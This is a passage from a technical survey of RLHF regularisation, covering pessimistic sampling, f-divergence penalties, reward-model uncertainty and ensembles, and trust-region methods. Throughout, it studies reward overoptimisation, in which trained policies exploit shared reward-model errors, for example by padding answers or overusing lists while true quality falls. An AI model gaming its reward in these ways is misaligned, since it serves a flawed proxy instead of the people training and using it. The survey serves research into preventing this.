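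The cap on the ratios also limits how many samples this method of accepting responses needs. The number is on the order of the largest ratio, about $R/\beta$, up to logarithmic factors. Simulating the KL-penalised policy in the same way could take $\exp(R/\beta)$ samples.

Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method with best-of-n on mathematics and science questions with known answers. They used the Phi-3-Mini model with 8,192 samples per question, three benchmarks and four reward models. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 pairings of benchmark and reward model, but many differences were within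 the margin of error.

The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it used the best value of $\beta$ for each pairing while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples. Best-of-n would have declined less with a smaller $n$. Huang and colleagues suggest that their theory predicts little difference between the methods on questions with right and wrong answers, because best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is then close to optimal.

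Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that such caution is sometimes excessive. They use the Tsallis divergences, a family with an order $q$ that runs from KL at $q=1$ to chi-squared at $q=2$, and choose the order separately for each prompt. A response's weight is

$$\Big[1 + (q-1)\,\frac{r}{\beta}\Big]^{1/(q-1)}$$

which approaches $\exp(r/\beta)$ as $q$ approaches 1 and is a straight line at $q=2$. To choose $q$, they scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and examine roughly the top $\sqrt{n}$ of them. If many responses score close to the maximum, they call the tail heavy and move towards chi-squared. If high scores are rare, they call it light and move towards KL, since only steep weighting will pick out the few best responses. This is not the sense in which Kwa and colleagues spoke of heavy tails, which concerned scores with no practical upper limit.

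Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on three reference models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models, taking up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, the true reward under best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while under the pessimistic method it levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the pessimistic method without the later decline seen in best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues caution that their estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples and can be wrong if the scores form several clusters.

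There are two reasons for doubt. The paper's weights for $q=2$ omit the threshold that the exact chi-squared solution subtracts, so they can never rule out a low-scoring response. Its formula for the pessimistic baseline omits the threshold too, and the early plateau may partly reflect this weaker selection. More importantly, the rule uses only the shape of the proxy score distribution, which doesn't show whether the high scores are correct. Steep weighting is the right choice if the rare high-scoring responses are excellent, but the worst choice if they resemble the rare bad answer in the χPO example.

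### Divergences that preserve variety

A chi-squared penalty does little for the KL penalty's other purpose, preserving a range of responses. In the earlier example, raters split 80 to 20 between two responses that the reference model gives equally often. At $\beta=0.1$, the minority's choice keeps a probability of 0.0001% under the ordinary KL penalty and 0.0007% under χPO's combined penalty. A pure chi-squared penalty reduces it to zero. The chi-squared penalty is large only when the policy makes a response many times more likely than the reference model does, and always giving the majority's choice only doubles that response's probability.

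KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which have the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The usual penalty, often called reverse KL, has $f(z)=z\log z$. Forward KL has $f(z)=-\log z$ and averages the log ratio over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, so it becomes large when the policy almost never gives responses that the reference model often gives. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise between the two that measures how far both distributions are from their average.

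These divergences differ greatly in how heavily they penalise favouring a rare response. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to one response and scales down all the others by the same factor. The divergence then depends on how rare that response was before the change.

| Divergence | Response had probability 1 in 1,000 | Response had probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.10 | 0.11 |
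| Jensen–Shannon | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Reverse KL (the usual penalty) | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| Chi-squared | 9.8 | 10,000 |

(The Jensen–Shannon figures are twice the standard definition, to match the paper discussed next.) The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties barely change between the two columns. They can discourage a policy from dropping common responses, but they barely distinguish a response that probably resembles something in the reward model's training data from one that almost certainly doesn't. Reverse KL lies in between, which may help explain why it came to be used for both purposes.

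Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) generalised DPO to this family in *Beyond Reverse KL*, calling the method f-DPO. The optimal policy satisfies $r = \beta f'(z)$ plus a constant, so the loss replaces the logarithm in DPO with $f'$. This works only if $f'$ is undefined at zero, which ensures that the optimal policy gives every response some probability. Chi-squared, unlike forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, does not meet this condition, so χPO needs an extra KL term.

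They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, then drew 25 replies to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much those replies overlap, so lower values mean more variety.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

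Forward KL gave the most varied replies but lost 13 points of accuracy. Three intermediate divergences had accuracies between 57% and 62% and self-BLEU between 0.839 and 0.849. Jensen–Shannon was almost identical to reverse KL on every measure. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the test set probably had 256 comparisons, and the accuracies of Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL would then differ by a single comparison. As with χPO, changing the divergence also changes the strength of the penalty, so reverse KL with a larger $\beta$ might give some of the trade-off in the table.

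Wang and colleagues also tried these penalties in PPO, on a film-review sentiment task where they used the same score for training and evaluation. Adding forward KL or Jensen–Shannon to the reward made training unstable, because these penalties fluctuate far more than reverse KL. Moving them from the reward into a separate term of the loss helped, but f-DPO still reached a higher reward at a given divergence than either version of PPO. The task could not reveal overoptimization, because the proxy and the true reward were the same.

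Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, use f-divergences for a different purpose. Their method, f-DPG, trains the policy to approximate a fixed target distribution, and the divergence measures the policy's distance from that target instead of from the reference model. The target can be the optimal policy under the ordinary KL penalty. Networks usually cannot represent the target exactly, so the choice of divergence determines which approximation counts as closest, as in Dymetman's example of the five responses.

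Across thirteen tasks, such as reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles, Go and colleagues found that no single divergence was always best. Jensen–Shannon often gave a good balance between matching the preferences and keeping outputs varied. It frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin, even when they measured success by forward KL, and the differences persisted in models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But matching the target more closely is an improvement only if the target is sound. If the target contains the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, it includes every error in the reward model's scores, and a policy that matches it more closely will also reproduce those errors more closely.

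## Penalising the reward model's own uncertainty

All of these divergences use a response's probability under the reference model as a stand-in for the reliability of its score. The stand-in fails in both directions: harmless changes of wording can take a policy far from the reference model, and reward models misjudge even ordinary summaries. A more direct approach is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each response and deduct a charge for it:

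$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

Here $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of uncertainty. The penalty does not depend on the reference model, so a response that the reference model almost never gives gets no extra penalty if the reward model has good evidence for the score. A common response can still get a large penalty if its score is uncertain. The chi-squared penalty applies the same pessimism implicitly.

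Penalising uncertainty corrects for the way optimisation steers the policy towards responses that real reward models score highly without good evidence. The idealised reward model of Aouad and colleagues scores each response at its expected true reward, so with that model a penalty would only make the policy too cautious.

### Ignorance and disagreement among raters

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another because its training data included few similar comparisons, or because people really are evenly split. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty "epistemic" and the second "aleatoric". Collecting more comparisons reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

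*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, gives the standard way to separate them. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to one response winning, and let $\theta$ range over the models that fit the data. The variance of the label is then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{ignorance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

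If every plausible reward model predicts 50%, the total variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from disagreement among annotators. If half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average prediction and the total variance are unchanged, but 0.16 of the variance now comes from ignorance about which model is right.

Only ignorance is a reason to distrust the reward model's score. A penalty on disagreement lowers the reward of any response that divides people, however much data the reward model has, so it works against the minority opinions that Slocum and colleagues wanted to preserve. The Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for disagreement by treating each label as a weighted coin flip, so the only uncertainty about the reward itself is ignorance. Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for each response and fit both to the labels. *RewardUQ* classes that variance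 as disagreement, so a developer who uses it to measure ignorance may be penalising disagreement instead.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The usual estimator of this uncertainty is an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, but each extrapolates in its own way elsewhere, so a wider spread in their scores indicates that the data constrain the answer less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose five models score three responses as follows, with $\lambda=0.5$.

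| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all five models are right | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.05, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B: one model is badly wrong | 3.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 1.1 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| C: all five models are wrong | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.05, 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one model's error, and the other two rules reverse that order. But all three rank C highest, whatever its true quality.

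These rules need scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary, so each model can shift all its scores for a prompt by its own constant, and the minimum and variance would then partly reflect those shifts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and notes that developers often overlook it.

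Full ensembles take a lot of compute, since every member must score every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for adding an uncertainty estimate that needs less compute to an existing reward model. A reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, its embedding $z$, and computes the score from that. Most lightweight methods make use of this embedding. One method trains several small output networks, or heads, on the same embedding, with a penalty that keeps each head near its random starting weights so that the heads stay different. Another method, which takes somewhat more compute, gives each ensemble member its own small set of adjustable weights in every layer (LoRA adapters). Dropout needs only one model. It switches off random parts of the network on each pass and measures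 how much the score varies between passes.

A Bayesian last layer avoids multiple scores altogether. The reward is $\theta^\top z$, with a Gaussian prior on the weights $\theta$, and an approximation to the posterior gives

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top + \tau I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response and $\tau$ is the strength of the prior. (The exact approximation also gives more weight to close comparisons.) Suppose the embedding has one feature for accuracy and one for the use of lists, and in 100 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of accuracy but never in their use of lists. With $\tau=1$, a response with one unit of accuracy and no lists has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with a unit of lists and no accuracy has an uncertainty of 1. The estimate grows as a response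 moves in directions that the comparisons did not explore. It can register only novelty that the embedding registers, though, and if a strange response has a familiar embedding, its uncertainty will be low.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar formula but replaces $H$ with the covariance of the features over the fine-tuned model's outputs. When the reward is linear in those features, the resulting penalty amounts to pessimism about the weights. Like the KL penalty, it measures distance from the fine-tuned model, but it does so in the reward model's features rather than in probabilities, so it doesn't penalise a change of wording that leaves the features unchanged.

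Other reward models output a distribution of scores. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes using the variance of this distribution as a penalty during reinforcement learning. It also covers Bayesian reward models, in which the spread of scores comes from a posterior over the weights and so reflects a lack of knowledge.

### The entropic effective reward

Coste and colleagues chose their rules by intuition. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. Let $p(r|x,y)$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. Imagine an adversary who may replace it with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but must pay $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the worst the adversary can do:

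$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The solution repeats the derivation of the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed. With $Q^* = p\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$ and $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, the quantity in braces equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*) - \beta\log Z$, which is smallest when $Q=Q^*$. Hence

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

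If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = \exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and the formula reduces to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance-penalised rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. As $\beta$ grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ falls to zero, the exact formula approaches the lowest reward that $p$ allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. (A Bayesian derivation in the style of Korbak and colleagues gives the opposite sign, which suits a developer who is looking for responses to label.)

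Consider a familiar response with a modest score and an unfamiliar one with a higher score.

| Response | Mean | Variance | Effective reward at β = 0.1 | Effective reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The ranking changes at $\beta = 0.12$. Suppose the same $\beta$ also weights the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the mean scores alone would multiply the reference model's odds of the unfamiliar response over the familiar one by 22,000. Under the effective rewards, it divides them by 7.4. At $\beta = 0.5$, it would multiply the odds by 7.4 under the mean scores and by 4.6 under the effective rewards, which is not very different.

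Using one $\beta$ in both places again ties two effects together. Lowering it loosens the pull towards the reference model and also makes the policy more averse to uncertainty. This is partly reasonable, because a policy that moves further from the reference model needs more caution. But a developer who wants both to stay close to the reference model and to be very cautious cannot do so, since at $\beta=0.5$ the penalty for uncertainty nearly vanishes. With a KL weight of 0.5 and a separate pessimism coefficient of 0.1, the familiar response would keep its lead of 0.2 points, and the policy would raise that response's odds by a factor of 1.5. Hahami and colleagues tie the coefficients for simplicity but write that the two "play distinct roles and need not coincide".

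The Gaussian form can also be too harsh. Hahami and colleagues give the example of an ensemble of ten in which eight members give a suspect response a high score and two flag it. If the scores are 2 and 0, the mean is 1.6 and the variance 0.64. At $\beta=1$, the exact formula gives 1.18 and the Gaussian one 1.28, but at $\beta=0.1$ they give 0.16 and −1.6, even though no member scored the response below zero. Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the Gaussian form for small ensembles, because the finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

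### Ensembles in training

Coste and colleagues tested their rules in a setup like the one Gao and colleagues devised, in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate noise in human judgements. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of that data and the random initialisation of the output layer.

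The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average single model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by the minimum reward, or by the mean with a penalty for variance, did not.

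Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 did, without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

They also found that during PPO with noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean reward, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$. The penalty evidently keeps the policy where the models agree. The entropic formula would set $\lambda$ much higher, at 50 for a KL weight of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. Either way, the success of these runs is little evidence for or against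 tying $\lambda$ to the KL weight.

The label noise is also easier to handle than real noise, because random mislabelling doesn't favour any particular kind of response. Real annotators who prefer long answers bias every reward model in the ensemble towards length.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. To make the members of their ensembles differ more, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models' accuracies on held-out preference data had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet the training comparisons evidently left a lot undetermined, because when two of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the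 best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not.

The table shows results for policies trained with PPO to give helpful replies. The figures are rewards from a larger T5 model, and the ensembles use the mean of five scores.

| Reward model size | KL weight | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
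|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 220 million | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 220 million | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 3 billion | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With a strong KL penalty, the ensembles make no difference because the policy rarely produces responses on which the reward models disagree. The ensembles help as the penalty weakens, but their advantage has limits. With the small reward models, even the most diverse ensemble loses half a point when the KL weight drops from 0.05 to 0.025. With the 3-billion-parameter models, both ensembles did best at 0.01, the lowest weight tested, so a lower weight might also have worked. The experiment included no runs without a KL penalty.

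Penalising disagreement between the reward models added little here. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. With different pretraining, this gave 2.69 instead of 2.65 for the large models at the weakest penalty, but 0.64 instead of 1.22 for the small ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging models that make different errors, which is not really an uncertainty penalty. Coste and colleagues found that pessimism helped more, perhaps because their ensemble members were more alike or their labels were noisier.

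Scoring with the larger T5 model may also make these results look too good, since that model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Ensembles also beat single models when judged by PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, but its ratings showed more overoptimization.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that the ensembles had failed to prevent. In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected replies contained a list. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Each member of the ensemble led to the same faults when used alone, though to varying degrees.

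Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout and other methods that don't account for distance from the data to have the same weakness.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the problem exact. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error of their mean has variance

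$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

and their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, is $\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$. The two always add up to $\sigma^2$. An ensemble of this kind is worth $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent models. For five models with $\sigma^2=1$:

| Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent models | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
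|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the models' errors become more correlated, their mean gets less reliable and their disagreement shrinks, so a penalty on disagreement is weakest where it is most needed. Adding models to the ensemble helps only up to a point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of any number of them is no more reliable than the mean of two independent models.

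Nothing computed from these scores can distinguish an error that all the models share from true quality, because the scores would be the same in both cases. In the example above, the models would also give response C scores of about 2 if it were excellent.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for policies. As an ensemble of $n$ randomly drawn reward models grows, the optimal policy's true reward converges to that of a policy trained on the average reward model, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This is the best attainable result for a given KL weight if the average is unbiased, but if all the models overrate lists, the average does too. With scores between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant in front of $1/\sqrt n$ is about 109 at a KL weight of 0.5 and about $5\times10^{18}$ at 0.05. The theorem therefore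 explains why ensembles help but guarantees almost nothing for an ensemble of five at typical settings.

The failure also occurs beyond small, older reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on language models' judgements and replaced a single evaluator with a group. The reward curve became smoother, but late in training the group's reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell, as they had with a single evaluator.

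### Calibration and newer estimators

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are, on average, as large as it implies. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for an ensemble of language reward models, estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error. They suspected this was because the ensemble's members all started from the same pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found later.

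*RewardUQ* provides the broadest comparison on recent models. It tests heads on a shared embedding, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout applied to a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian last layer. It starts from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Each estimator produces an interval around every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

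The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the shared-embedding heads did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the method. Estimators that keep the embedding fixed improved a lot when it came from a model already tuned as a reward model. When it came from a general model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which also adjust the underlying network and so depend less on the initial embedding's quality. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

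All the methods had well-calibrated intervals by the paper's measure, but that measure penalises only intervals that fail to cover the observed frequencies, so a very wide interval would also pass. The comparison also did not include reinforcement learning. RewardBench consists of fixed pairs of responses, whereas a policy trained against a reward model produces responses selected for their high scores.

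Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to output quantiles of the score. They then use a technique called conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose intervals wide enough to contain a set share of the true scores, here 90%. To test the uncertainty estimates, they measure how much of the variation in the labels the model explains on the half of each test set with the narrowest intervals.

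| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 36% | 56% | 85% |
| Ensemble | 40% | 63% | 88% |
| Best earlier method | 53% | 77% | 96% |
| Pan and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 99% |

Ordinary ensembles look mediocre by this measure. But the guarantee of 90% coverage holds only if new responses resemble the held-out ones, and training the policy changes the responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses may make the calibration less reliable, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

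Their way of using the uncertainty is also different. GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's distance from the average by

$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance of that response}}$$

so that a response with nine times as much noise as signal keeps a tenth of its influence. This shrinks the update without making it negative, so the policy gets no push away from uncertain responses, only a weaker push towards them. The group average itself stays unweighted. In their own example, a padded answer scores 20, a good concise one scores 8, and the average is 9. The correction nearly removes the reward for padding, but the concise answer still counts as below average and becomes less likely.

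Even if the uncertainty estimates were calibrated on average, the penalty might not help. Afrin and Shihab show that when a search picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, the winner's score can exceed its quality in expectation by up to $\sqrt{2\log K}$ standard deviations of the ensemble's error, or about 3.7 for a thousand candidates. If every candidate has the same estimated uncertainty, the penalty lowers every score equally and does not change which one is picked. It helps only when the candidates with the largest errors also have the largest estimated uncertainty.

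### Doing without the reference model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides the best evidence that pessimism can replace the reference penalty. It fine-tunes the reward model further to make it pessimistic. PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one when it used an ordinary reward model, but did better without the penalty when it used the pessimistic one. A policy can evidently do without a KL penalty if the reward model already gives low scores to the responses the penalty would have discouraged.

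Most of the other evidence supports reducing the KL penalty rather than removing it. Coste and colleagues cut its weight twentyfold but still needed some penalty, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the best weight halved with the smallest reward models. How far a developer can reduce the penalty probably depends on why the reward model errs. Scarce data and random label noise produce errors that differ between models, which an ensemble can detect. Lambert's account of practice also gives some reason for caution. He reports that many other regularisers have appeared in the literature and then disappeared from the next generation of models, while the KL penalty has stayed.

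A developer who replaces the KL penalty with an uncertainty penalty needs another way to keep responses varied. The reward after this penalty is still a fixed score for each response, so it cannot favour variety. The penalty is also largest for unfamiliar responses, which are the ones that exploration is supposed to try.

Confident errors can escape both the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty. Suppose the reference model used lists in 8% of its replies, as in the preference data. A policy that used them in half of its replies and changed nothing else would have a KL divergence of 0.6 nats from the reference model. At a KL weight of 0.05, the KL penalty would be 0.03 points, and the uncertainty penalty would add nothing if the ensemble's members all favoured lists. Finding such an error requires information from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking the ensemble against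 two independent measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because noise in a single imperfect judge would look just like an error that all the models share.

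## Trust regions: limiting each step instead of the total distance

The penalties so far all depend only on what a policy produces, not on how training reached it. A trust region instead limits how far one update may move the policy from the one just before it, whereas the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often. A policy that always gives the first answer is 0.69 nats from the reference model, and so is a policy that always gives the second. The KL divergence between these two policies is infinite, so an update from one to the other would violate any trust region but leave the KL penalty unchanged.

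Limiting each step helps keep the update's estimates reliable, since they come from the previous policy's responses, while limiting the total distance from the reference model helps keep the reward model's scores reliable. Even specialists conflate the two limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the reference penalty a "trust-region penalty", and *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lists trust-region updates among the methods that keep a fine-tuned model near its starting point. But *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) distinguishes drift between consecutive versions of a model from drift relative to a fixed reference.

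### One update in TRPO and PPO

An update starts with a batch of responses from the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The algorithm estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each token, meaning how much better the response did than expected. It then looks for a policy that would earn more, reusing the responses it already has:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t w_t A_t\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|s_t)}$$

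Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The estimate is accurate only near $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It ignores the fact that changing an early token changes which later tokens come up, and when some ratios are large, a handful of samples determine the result. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015, therefore maximises $L(\pi)$ subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta$$

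Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted TRPO's guarantee to language models. Suppose responses have at most $T$ tokens, rewards lie between $-\xi$ and $\xi$, and the update never moves more than a share $D$ of the probability at any token. Then

$$\text{actual gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

With $\xi=1$, $D=0.001$ and 100 tokens, the estimate is at most 0.02 too high. With 1,000 tokens it could be up to 2 too high, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. Another proven version, based on the average shift, is tighter for long responses. More importantly for RLHF, the reward in this inequality is whatever training maximises, so even a perfect trust region would ensure only that the proxy reward rises steadily.

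TRPO's constraint is hard to enforce in large networks, so PPO clips the ratio instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a token has probability 0.20 and an advantage of 1, with the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$. Raising the probability to 0.24 raises the token's term from 1 to 1.2. The term stays at 1.2 beyond that, so raising the probability further gains nothing. With an advantage of −1, lowering the probability below 0.16 gains nothing. But the next batch comes from the new policy, so the next update starts from 0.24. If the token keeps getting a positive advantage, eight such updates raise its probability from 0.20 to 0.86, even though each one stays within the clipping range.

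Clipping is also a crude limit on a single step, because it can block a small change in the distribution and allow a much larger one. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO blocks the first change because the ratio of new to old probability is 100, far outside the clipping range, even though only about 1% of the total probability has moved. It allows the second, which moves 19%, because the ratio is 0.808, just inside the range. If all other tokens are treated as a single alternative, KL(old || new) is about 0.01 nats for the first change and 0.18 for the second.

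### Mirror descent and REBEL

Mirror descent replaces the hard limit with a penalty on each step. At iteration $t$ it solves the ordinary KL-penalised problem with the current policy in place of the reference model:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{\eta r}$$

A larger step size $\eta$ weakens the penalty on each update. If the reward stays the same, the updates multiply, so a policy that starts at the reference model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta T r}$ after $T$ iterations. This is exactly the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. At $\eta=1$, the penalty on each step is one point of reward per nat, twenty times the usual 0.05. Yet the policy reaches the optimum for a reference penalty of 0.05 after 20 iterations, and for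 a penalty of 0.005 after 200.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turned this update into a practical method. (They are not the Gao, Schulman and Hilton who fitted the overoptimization curves.) REBEL draws two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt and fits the policy by least squares, so that the change in their log odds matches the difference in their rewards:

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right) - \big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right]^2$$

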